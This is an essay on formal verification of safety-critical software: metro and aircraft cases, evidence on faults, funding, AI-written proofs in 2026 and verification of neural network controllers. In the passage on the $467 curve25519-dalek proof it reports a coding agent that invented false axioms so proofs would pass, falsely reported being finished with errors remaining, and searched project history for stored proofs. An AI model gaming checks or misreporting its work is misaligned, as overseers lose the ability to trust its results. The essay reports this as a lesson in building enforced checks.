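The software that keeps trains safe on Line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line built to carry 25,000 passengers an hour in each direction, has the longest operating record. The developers produced 86,000 lines of code and had to prove about 27,800 statements, according to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list. Software proved 92% of them automatically, and people proved the remaining 2,250 or so in about seven person-months.

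According to slides quoted by a Usenet user named Claude, Paris Metro Line 14 was still running version 1.0 of its software in 2010, and nobody had detected a bug in it. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability. CLEARSY sells the proof tool that the developers used, so it has an incentive to advertise the record, but a serious failure on a busy metro line would be hard to hide.

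If 20 trains each ran 18 hours a day for the line's first 12 years, they ran for about 1.6 million hours in total. A clean record over that time would show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than about once in 500,000 hours. The highest level of the general safety standard for such systems requires fewer than one in 100 million hours. The record is therefore consistent with software that meets this requirement, but also with software that fails dangerously 200 times as often. Other driverless metros rarely have serious accidents either, and many of them run software that nobody has proved correct.

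In a less successful case from the same slides, engineers reconstructed a specification for a train controller from an older system of wired circuits, then proved completely that the new software met it. The train still could not stop precisely at stations, because the specification didn't describe a controller that would make it do so.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A wrong specification can also kill people. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor showed that it was too high.

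MCAS did what Boeing had specified. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, the program moved the tail surface to lower the nose. If the pilots corrected this and the reading stayed high, the program waited five seconds and did it again. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and the crew countered the program more than 20 times.

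Verification would have shown that the code met this specification, and both aircraft would still have crashed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail surface. Like the assumption that the tank's level sensor has no delay, this was about the program's surroundings. Stating Boeing's assumption formally might have prompted someone to question it.

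Proof could have caught a different fault in the same aircraft. Boeing's requirements called for a warning to the pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the display software did not meet this requirement, because the warning worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator. Anyone trying to prove that the software met the requirement would have found the fault. A working warning might have helped the crews understand what was happening, but nobody knows whether it would have prevented either crash.

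### Why the cause is hard to establish

Even a large difference between proved and unproved software could have other causes. Suppose that careful teams leave one fault per thousand lines and ordinary teams leave five, and that proof makes no difference at all. If careful teams write 80% of the proved software but only 20% of the rest, the averages will be:

- proved software: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 faults per thousand lines
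- other software: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 faults per thousand lines

Proof would then appear to cut faults by 57% while doing nothing.

Praxis seems to have been good at writing software whether or not it proved anything about the code. Amey reports 0.75 faults per thousand lines for the company's display system for air traffic controllers, and 0.04 for a system that issues security certificates for smart cards. The first project involved very little proof. Chapman says that only about 30% of the second system's code was in SPARK, and describes flow analysis of that part but no proof.

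Companies prefer to publish their successes, which makes the problem worse. Chapman, however, describes a project in which developers wrote and tested ordinary code before trying to convert it to SPARK. The conversion forced late changes, the system did not meet its requirements, and the customer had to reconsider what it wanted. Counts based on published projects probably omit many like this one.

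Comparing parts of the same system removes some of the differences between systems. In *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods* (1997), Pfleeger and Hatton compared the formally and informally designed parts of Praxis's air traffic display system. They found little difference in the number of faults before delivery, but the formally designed parts needed fewer corrections afterward. However, Praxis had chosen which parts to design formally, so those parts may have been easier to get right.

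A US National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), edited by Daniel Jackson, Martyn Thomas and Lynette Millett. It concluded that nobody had collected good enough data on how often software fails or how well different development methods prevent failures. The committee wanted developers to state exactly which properties their software has and supply evidence for them, but it did not recommend making any one method compulsory. It thought testing alone would rarely be enough for the most critical properties, and that proof would often be the best way to fill the gap. With so little data, the committee was relying on the judgment of its expert members, some of whom had spent their careers on formal methods.

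Later studies have improved the evidence only a little. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) surveyed people who had worked on 62 industrial projects that used formal methods. About 92% said quality had improved, but they were mostly enthusiasts judging their own work.

A more informative recent example is Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access which data. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that proofs revealed four bugs and automated testing revealed 21 more. Many of the tests also depended on formal methods, so this result conflicts less with the SHOLIS result than it appears to. The team wrote a simple formal model of how the language should behave, generated millions of random inputs, and looked for cases in which the model and the real program produced different results. Much of the benefit of a formal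 specification may come from using it to test the code, which is encouraging for a water company with an old controller that would be too expensive to prove correct.

A government that pays for verification could run a better study by choosing at random which of a set of similar components to prove correct, having a separate team search all of them for faults, and publishing the results. Because the study would count faults instead of accidents, it could give a useful answer with dozens of components instead of hundreds of waterworks.

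### How large a reduction to expect

The evidence indicates that verification greatly reduces faults where code departs from its specification, including crashes caused by memory errors or overflows. In code covered by fully checked proofs, these faults seem so rare that determined searches find few or none. Nobody has enough data to express the reduction as a reliable percentage. Writing a formal specification and proving things about it also exposes contradictions and missing cases, although the best figures for this come from one project. There is no good evidence that proof reduces faults in sensors, in unverified connecting code, or in people's understanding of what a system should do.

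The effect on accidents depends on how many of them begin with the kind of fault that proof removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving industrial control systems in *Out of Control*, a guide first published in 1995. It classified each by the stage at which the main cause arose:

| Stage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 15 |
| Design and implementation | 5 |
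| Installation and commissioning | 2 |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 |

A perfect proof that the code met its specification could have prevented at most the five incidents caused by design and implementation. Repeating the proof after every change might have prevented up to seven more, or 12 of the 34 incidents (35%) in total. The real figure would be lower, because some of these faults were in hardware. Formal work on the specifications might also have prevented some of the 15 incidents that began there. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that a government that pays only for proofs about code, and not for work on specifications, would miss the most common cause of failure.

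## Public funding for verification, and proofs written by AI

Governments that funded verification mostly paid for better ways to write proofs. AI has since made many proofs cheap enough for a small company. The cost of specifications and of models of physical equipment hasn't fallen as much, so public money would probably do more good now if spent on them.

### What governments have paid for

DARPA has run about ten programs on formal methods in twelve years. The best known is HACMS, whose rebuilt quadcopter withstood professional hackers. Later programs addressed problems that HACMS left open. V-SPELLS helps engineers replace parts of old software without breaking the rest, ARCOS tried to automate gathering evidence for certification, and PROVERS aims to let ordinary engineers keep a proof up to date as they change the code.

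These programs produced useful tools and some impressive demonstrations, but few figures on how much safer any system became. DARPA's Capstone projects, which began in 2025, should provide some, because they apply formal methods to existing systems and measure each system's security before and after. Comparing a system with itself avoids the usual problem that teams who choose proof tend to be more careful anyway. But almost any system will improve if skilled engineers spend a year or two on it, so the results would be more convincing if another team had the same time and money to improve a similar system by ordinary methods.

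Two DARPA programs from 2026, CLARA and Intrinsic Market Resilience, are too recent to judge. CLARA offers up to $2 million each to projects that combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning, so that an AI system's conclusions come with a proof people can follow.

Britain put more money behind a single idea, that AI could write a controller together with a proof that the controller is safe within a mathematical model of its surroundings. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the government, gave its Safeguarded AI program £59 million to pursue this. Possible uses included balancing the electricity grid. ARIA set aside £18 million for a new organization to build specialized AI for the work. It dropped that part in late 2025, when general-purpose models were improving quickly, and shifted to modeling and proof tools that any AI could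 use. The decision now looks sound, because general-purpose coding agents wrote some of the cheapest proofs of 2026.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

CISA and its co-authors argued that markets do little to extend rigorous analysis beyond the few problems where it is already profitable. The basic reason, given in Dubray's *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), is that writing and maintaining a formal model has historically cost more than it returns.

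It may still have been worth the cost to all the users together. Suppose a proof of a common pump controller costs $1 million and saves each of 200 waterworks $20,000 in expected damage. The total saving is $4 million, but no single waterworks would pay for the proof. The vendor could pay and raise its price, but only if customers can tell a good proof from a worthless one.

Private investors have since become much more interested. Axiom, a startup that began by proving mathematical theorems, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Axiom's rival Harmonic has raised a total of $295 million, and that a newer company, &Truth, has raised $70 million. These sums total $565 million, several times the budget of Safeguarded AI, although some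 of the money pays for work on pure mathematics.

AI that writes proofs now attracts private funding, but the companies' choice of customers still supports the older argument for public funding. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic's system can verify chip designs and programs written in C, and that chipmakers including Nvidia are testing it. A chipmaker sells millions of copies of one design and can lose a lot of money on a single fault, which makes it a much more attractive customer than a water company with a 20-year-old controller.

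Public research also helped create this industry. DARPA partly funded one of the most striking AI-written proofs of 2026, and its lead author then joined &Truth.

### DeepMind's proof of Signal's code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified the core of Signal's encryption. Signal keeps changing the keys that protect messages, so someone who steals a phone's current keys should be unable to read earlier messages, and should lose access to later ones once the phones have exchanged new keys. Researchers had analyzed the design before, but DeepMind wanted to prove that the compiled program, the instructions that a processor runs, has these properties.

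The work combined people and AI agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026):

1. The researchers chose the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications or proofs.
2. Agents described in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, how an Arm processor's instructions, its memory and Linux processes behave.
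3. Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million about the compiled program's instructions. Lean's checker verified the proofs.
5. Agents then audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to examine.

The work took four weeks. The proofs cover the secrecy of messages, the identity of the people exchanging them, and protection after some thefts of keys. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) reports that about 26,000 lines, containing the specifications and the description of the machine, have to be trusted without proof. That is 0.4% of the 6.5 million lines in total. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in 130 hours, while reading the full total would take about 18 years. Specifications should be read more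 slowly, but a small team could still do it.

Verifying the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof then relies on an accurate description of the processor.

The team also put two bugs that had been fixed long ago back into the code, and the system proved that each altered program was insecure. This matters because a specification can be so weak that even a faulty program meets it. But two bugs are not many, and the team knew about both. A harder test would have outsiders plant faults without saying where.

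The proof covers conversations between two people, not group chats or accounts used on several devices, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*. It also omits some protections against quantum computers. The researchers assumed that certain basic cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code. They did not verify the rest of the app, so a malicious addition that copied messages after decryption could go undetected. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol, but DeepMind did not examine either.

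DeepMind also had a head start, because others had already verified smaller parts of Signal's code. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) describes Signal Shot, a public project begun in April 2026 to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. Google would not disclose what its own proof cost, and a company that sells the underlying AI can afford far more computing than a water utility. It is therefore difficult to judge whether the researchers' hope of doing the same for medical devices and power grids is realistic.

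Tom's Hardware quotes the team's main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. They also found that writing specifications against real code severely tested the published literature, which suggests that some descriptions of even a well-studied protocol are too imprecise to prove anything about.

### A proof for $467

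A cheaper project from the same year does have a published price. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, a library that does some of Signal's cryptographic arithmetic. The proof shows that the library's functions compute what they should. It doesn't show that the cryptography is secure, or that the program's timing leaks no secrets. Some news reports exaggerated by calling the work a verification of Signal's protocol.

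People supplied a contract for each public function, stating what the function guarantees to the code that calls it, and a library of mathematical facts that the proof could assume. A coding agent then wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, and the AI model cost $466.99 to use. The checker confirmed 2,031 items, at about 23 cents each.

The library's earlier verification took three people five months. If each worked on it full time at $15,000 a month, it cost $225,000, nearly 500 times the AI's bill. The true saving is smaller. Sun and colleagues point out that the five months are elapsed time, not time worked, and that their 11.4 hours began only after people had written the contracts, divided up the work and chosen its order. They had also tuned their system on this library. But even if the human effort was a tenth of the full-time figure, it would still have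 cost about 50 times the AI's bill.

The team's first attempt is a warning for regulators. An early version of the system reported completing 97.1% of the proofs. People who audited the result found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up, and 10 of those axioms were false. One in effect made any string of bytes the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked locally but broke proofs elsewhere.

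The agent's instructions had forbidden both kinds of mistake, but nothing enforced them. Software enforced only the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held throughout. The team therefore added automatic checks that reject new axioms, broken neighboring proofs and several other shortcuts. The same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45 when it started afresh, so lack of ability had not been the main problem.

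Without these checks and the rest of the team's system, the newer model also did badly. Its run cost $1,117.17, and it reported that it had finished when seven errors remained. It also tried 38 times to search the project's history, where an earlier proof might have been stored.

Prices this low depend on the task and the model. In *ProofCoder* (2026), one setup with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proved only 111 of 200 statements about ordinary programs, at an average cost of 52 cents per statement attempted. It did worst on statements about loop invariants, proving 58 of 121.

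Proofs written with AI are still long. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a verification of parts of Microsoft's cryptographic library that needed 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of code. That is about 14 lines of Lean per line of code, a ratio between those of CompCert and seL4. Such proofs used to be expensive because people had to write them, but agents now write most of the lines.

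### Keeping proofs up to date

Updates were a major weakness of handmade proofs, as the seL4 team and the engineers at Darlington found. AI has made updating proofs much faster. *SafeJIT* is a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Partway through the project, the researcher decided that the proofs needed a different logical foundation, and the AI agent had to move about 28,000 lines to it. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that the researcher wrote no proofs and contributed about 180 prompts, 68 of which were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" Other prompts mattered more, such as one that led the agent to make the proofs survive recompilation.

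Agents also moved CompCert, the verified compiler, from one proof language to another in six weeks, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026). The original took three person-years, though translating a finished proof is easier than finding one. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a third case, in which the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety check in the programming language Move, using Claude to repair proofs and handle routine cases. This took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Some steps still needed human ideas, including the handling of function calls, which took two days.

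Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether people will be able to maintain proofs written by AI. This may matter less than it used to, because a vendor that can regenerate a proof for a few hundred dollars can discard the old one after each update, provided the specification is still right. If the update changes what the controller is supposed to do, someone has to revise the specification first.

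| Project | What AI did | Published time or cost | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Signal | Wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean | Four weeks | Chose the scope; reviewed every specification and the flagged 1% |
| Sun and colleagues, curve25519-dalek | Wrote internal specifications and proofs | 11.4 hours, $467 | Wrote the contracts; supplied the trusted library and order of work |
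| SafeJIT | Wrote and migrated the proofs | About 180 prompts | Made design decisions; checked the theorem and its assumptions |
| Move | Repaired proofs and did routine cases | 27 working days | Found new proof strategies |

### Can AI write the specification too?

Some experts expect verification to become routine. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks AI's ability no longer limits verification. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) describes the remaining barrier as "platform readiness", meaning tools that can handle software at scale. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who co-founded &Truth, told Metz of The New York Times that AI's success with mathematical conjectures can carry over to software.

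In de Moura's main example, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression program, in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The AI's version also passed zlib's existing tests, which such a program would presumably fail.

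The most encouraging result is in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), where Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a benchmark of small programming exercises. Each exercise comes with a description of what the program should do, but often nobody has written one for a pump controller. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), a practitioner describes a case closer to ordinary work. Claude readily produced obvious rules about what must never happen, but the practitioner and a client could not get it to state a good rule about what must eventually happen. A valve controller needs both kinds. One that closes a valve during an alarm and never reopens it may satisfy every rule against flooding while leaving the town without water. The practitioner warned that this criticism of Claude might soon be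 obsolete.

A more lasting problem is that several AI models can misunderstand a request in the same way. *FCP* (2026) tested this by having two AI "formalizers" turn the same plain-language task into precise requirements. Of 1,535 requirements that had passed millions of test calls, the system proved 1,517 for every possible input, and checks and proofs together flagged all 72 planted bugs. On a task about gift cards, however, both formalizers misread the request in the same way. The proofs confirmed that the code would always meet both formalizers' requirements, but those requirements did not match the request.

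Separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared some of the same faults. Asking a second AI to write the specification is still worthwhile because disagreements between the two versions reveal ambiguities. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, particularly if the models were trained on much of the same text.

Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn of a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications as well as the proofs. Proofcraft has a commercial reason to give this warning, since it sells expertise that AI might replace, but DeepMind, which has the opposite interest, agrees with much of it. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that the team did not want AI to set the goals and then write the proofs, which would be like taking an exam it had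 written itself. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* quotes him as favoring a middle ground, in which people review the specifications and the flagged sections.

An AI can draft a specification, and often a good one, but for now, it seems, somebody who knows the plant has to check it. A reviewer can look for a bad specification with little effort by planting faults in the program and seeing whether the proof fails, as DeepMind did with two old bugs. The reviewer can also run ordinary tests alongside the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote security software and combined proofs with published test cases, trials against other companies' software, and checks for secrets leaking through timing. It concludes that no single check is enough. Will Wilson, the head of the testing company Antithesis, says the company spent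 millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults through its own tests. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the same thing happened with SHOLIS and Cedar.

None of these methods can confirm that a specification is complete. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check other software's answers, under strict controls that kept them from quietly altering the specifications. People still had to judge whether the specifications were adequate, because no tool could do so.

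### Pumps, pipes and old code

The recent successes are mostly in cryptography, where much of the groundwork already existed. Sun and colleagues also verified a program for ChaCha20, a standard encryption method. The verification took the agent 15 minutes and cost $4.14. People wrote the formal specification, but they could base it on a public standard that defines every step of the calculation, and no comparable document exists for what the pumps in a particular town should do.

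A processor is also easier to describe than a pump. Its manufacturer publishes what each instruction does, and every working copy does the same thing, whereas pumps wear out. The proof for the water tank assumed that the pump removes 0.8 m of water a minute, against an inflow of at most 0.5 m. If wear halves the pump's output to 0.4 m, the level can rise by 0.1 m a minute with the pump running until the tank overflows. An AI could redo the proof in seconds with the new figure, but someone has to measure the pump's output first.

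DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, gave Harmonic's system a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. The laboratory told CNA that four hours later the system had recreated some of the reactor's control software. This is impressive progress, but few waterworks have a research paper describing their equipment, and writing control software does not show that the software's model of the equipment is accurate.

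Old programs have become somewhat easier to verify, because tools can now work directly on compiled code. This helps operators whose vendors won't share the source code or no longer exist. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes one such approach, which also avoids part of the specification problem. Many programs already have a fuzz harness, a small program that calls them with huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. The system treats the harness as the specification and tries to prove that no input can cause a failure the harness would catch. The goal is to make verification as routine as fuzzing.

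The proof applies only to the calls the harness makes. So far, the method handles only self-contained programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor. Many industrial controllers run several tasks at once, often on processors that nobody has modeled formally.

Another option is to recover a specification by watching the old system run. Dubray describes a method that grades specifications against records captured from a working program. For a controller that has run safely for 20 years, this could supply a useful first draft. But the records may include unnoticed mistakes, and they may omit the rare emergency that matters most. An engineer therefore has to decide which parts of the old behavior were intended.

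### What public money could buy now

Governments may do the most good by funding public specifications for common types of equipment, along with measured models of how that equipment behaves and fails. No single waterworks has much reason to pay for these, and a vendor that did would be helping its competitors. If three engineers, at £150,000 each, took a year to write and test a specification and model for one type of pump controller, the £59 million that Britain gave Safeguarded AI would pay for about 130 such projects. Vendors could adapt the results and use commercial AI to write the proofs.

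An error in a widely used public specification would spread to every controller proved against it. The funder should pay a separate team to look for flaws in each specification before anyone relies on it, by planting faults and searching for dangerous programs that still satisfy it. The funder should also pay for corrections as long as operators use the equipment. Research budgets often run out before then, so this money would be better placed with a permanent body than with a five-year program.

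Governments could also pay to verify old controllers that many small operators use but vendors have no reason to work on. The first projects should probably be small safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, where engineers can agree on the requirement and visit enough sites to check the assumptions. A grant could require the team to publish its total costs, including the hours people spent on specifications, which neither DeepMind nor Sun and colleagues reported. It could also require an account of failed attempts, which companies seldom publicize. A regulator deciding whether to require proof would need to know how often attempts fail.

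## Verifying controllers that are neural networks

The AI-written proofs of 2026 mostly concern programs with explicit instructions and specifications that somebody could write down, but people often train a neural network because they can't state rules for the task. Tools can still prove some properties of networks. Where they can't, engineers can sometimes put a small verified program between the network and the equipment.

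### Proving a limit on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a).

Each "max" is one artificial neuron, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose that y controls a valve and must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method calculates with whole ranges, as the static analysis of the water tank did. The sum 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore shows only that y is at most 2 − 0 = 2, which is too weak to prove the limit. The estimate is too high because it uses a = 1 for the first neuron and a = 0 for the second, and a can't be both at once.

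Splitting the range of a at 0.5 removes enough of this error:

- If a is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron's output is at most 1 and the second's is at least 0, so y is at most 1.
- If a is between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron's output is at most 2 and the second's is at least 0.5, so y is at most 1.5.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.5. With k equal pieces instead of two, the same method gives a limit of 1 + 1/k. The true maximum is 1, at a = 1 and b = 0, so proving a limit within 0.01 of it this way takes 100 pieces.

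Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Since 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, the first neuron's output never rises above the straight line (2/3)(2a − b + 1), which meets it at both ends of that range. The second neuron always outputs a, because a is never negative. Therefore

y ≤ (2/3)(2a − b + 1) − a = (a − 2b + 2)/3 ≤ 1,

which is the exact maximum, without any splitting. The best tools combine straight-line limits of this kind with splitting, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report.

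### Why splitting gets out of hand

In larger networks the straight lines are usually too loose, so the tool has to split the input ranges. The pressure model described earlier had 50 sensor readings as inputs. Halving each reading's range once gives 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a million of them a second would need about 36 years.

A tool can also split the problem into cases by whether each neuron's sum is negative or positive. Thirty neurons whose sign is undecided can produce a billion cases, but a tool can often prove the property for a large group of cases at once, so in practice it checks few of them individually. The work depends more on how many neurons stay undecided than on how many the network has.

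Some small networks will probably always be hard to verify. One set of problems in the competition consists of logic puzzles rewritten as networks. A puzzle might require that "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron for each condition and some others to rule out values between 0 and 1, so it can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that quickly verified every network would quickly solve every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that. In the 2026 competition, four tools nevertheless solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

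### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The historical test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early version kept its advice in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

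In 2017 a team led by Guy Katz published a method for verifying these networks, along with ten properties to check. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved many of them in about two seconds.

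The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks failed about a quarter of the checks. Some of these failures may be harmless, because certain properties restrict the scores and not the advice. Each proof covers only a single piece of advice. A proof that two aircraft never collide would also have to describe how both move over many successive decisions.

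Competitors now work on much larger networks. α,β-CROWN found a proof or a counterexample for 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition. The table shows its results on a few types of network.

| What the networks do | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
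| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognize objects in a room | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognize traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classify large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of what a tool can prove about it. Some properties of the largest network allowed only one pixel of the photograph to change. No tool proved any properties of the traffic-sign networks, which were at most a seventieth of that size.

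Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One network trained this way correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of small images, while ordinary networks classify well over 95% correctly. For 66% of the images, the network was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range would not alter the result. When the developers trained a network to withstand changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57% and the proven share to 35%.

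### Whether to believe the tools

Most of these tools do not yet produce a proof that a small checker could verify, so users must trust the whole tool. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or failed to back up a counterexample. Agate, a new, unfinished tool, accounted for most of these errors because of a bug in how it reported counterexamples.

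False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, since anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of two small image networks, while no other tool proved more than 123. The organizers can penalize a false proof only when someone finds a counterexample, and the designers of this test had removed the cases where counterexamples were easy to find. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten wrong results on other tests.

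Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so a network proved to stay within a limit can still cross it in practice if it comes very close. The overflow in the textbook binary search reflects the same kind of gap between a proof and a real machine. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Until tools produce them, a regulator should want at least two independently written tools to agree.

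AI has made such tools easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck with an AI coding agent in two months. It came second, close behind α,β-CROWN, and the organizers recorded no wrong results for it.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

The competition includes only properties that somebody could write as formulas. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows a pedestrian. If someone could, engineers could use the formula instead of the network.

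Researchers therefore prove substitutes. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's classification of it. For example, if a network recognizes a pedestrian in a photograph, a tool might prove that it still would if every pixel became slightly lighter or darker. But when the pedestrian takes a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than that, and the proof no longer applies. The substitute for the room-recognition networks in the table is more realistic because it is based on movements of the camera, but these movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter.

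Another substitute uses a second network that generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance. The tool then checks whether the tested network estimates that distance correctly for a whole range of generated pictures. Of 21 such problems, α,β-CROWN proved eight and found counterexamples to 12. This check is closer to what a carmaker wants to know, but a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply in fog if the generator never learned to draw fog.

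"Dispatch power wisely" is hard to specify for a different reason. Grid operators can measure everything involved, but they disagree about how much customers should pay to make a blackout less likely and how to weigh cost against pollution. They do agree on physical limits. The power-grid networks in the competition predict how to run generators at low cost, and the properties to be verified cover the balance of supply and demand, line loads, generator output, and voltage. Proofs of these properties apply only to patterns of demand close to one that already has a known solution. A network could also respect all four limits and still leave no spare capacity if a power station fails.

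### A gate around the network

When engineers can specify a controller's safety limits but not its task, they can let a neural network perform the task and use a runtime gate to enforce the limits. A runtime gate is a simple verified program that checks each action of a complex controller and replaces unsafe ones.

Suppose a neural network now decides when to pump water from the tank, perhaps to use electricity when it is cheap. The water level must still stay between 1 and 9 m. Inflow raises it by up to 0.5 m a minute, and the pump lowers it by 0.8 m a minute. At the start of each minute, the gate checks the level. Above 8.5 m it forces the pump on, and below 1.8 m it forces the pump off. Otherwise it passes on the network's command.

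If the level starts a minute between 1 and 9 m, it also ends the minute in that range:

- Above 8.5 m, the pump is on. The level ends no higher than 9 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 8.7 m and stays above 8.5 − 0.8 = 7.7 m.
- Below 1.8 m, the pump is off. The level can't fall, so it stays at 1 m or more, and it ends below 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 m.
- Between 1.8 and 8.5 m, the network may do anything. With the pump on and no inflow, the level ends no lower than 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 m. With the pump off and the heaviest inflow, it ends no higher than 8.5 + 0.5 = 9 m.

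The range is therefore an invariant, and the limits hold at every reading. They hold between readings too if water flows in and out at a steady rate during each minute. To allow for a cloudburst, the engineers can lower the upper threshold to 8 m, as in the original tank program.

The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it would be just as short for a network with 138 million of them, and it stays valid if the vendor retrains the network or an attacker takes control of it. The proof does require that the network can reach the pump only through the gate and can't alter the gate. A verified kernel such as seL4 can help to ensure both.

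The proof also depends on the equipment. The pump must start and stop on command and remove the full 0.8 m a minute, and inflow must never exceed 0.5 m a minute. The sensor must be accurate, or the engineers must know how inaccurate it can be. If its readings can be wrong by 0.1 m either way, the thresholds have to move to 8.4 and 1.9 m. If the readings are two minutes old, as in the earlier example, three minutes can pass before a command based on new information takes effect. The thresholds then have to be 9 − 3 × 0.5 = 7.5 m and 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 m. This shrinks the range in which the network's commands are unrestricted from 6.7 to 4.1 m, and a better sensor would widen it.

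The gate guarantees only the level. The network could still switch the pump on and off every minute until the motor burned out, unless the engineers added a rule against that and proved the gate again.

In 2018 Google and DeepMind described a similar arrangement in Google's data centers, where an AI system directly controlled cooling equipment. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best settings that met a list of safety limits. The data center's own control system then checked those settings against separate limits before applying them. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%. They described no formal proof, so this is evidence that a gate can work with a useful neural network, but not that anyone had verified the gate.

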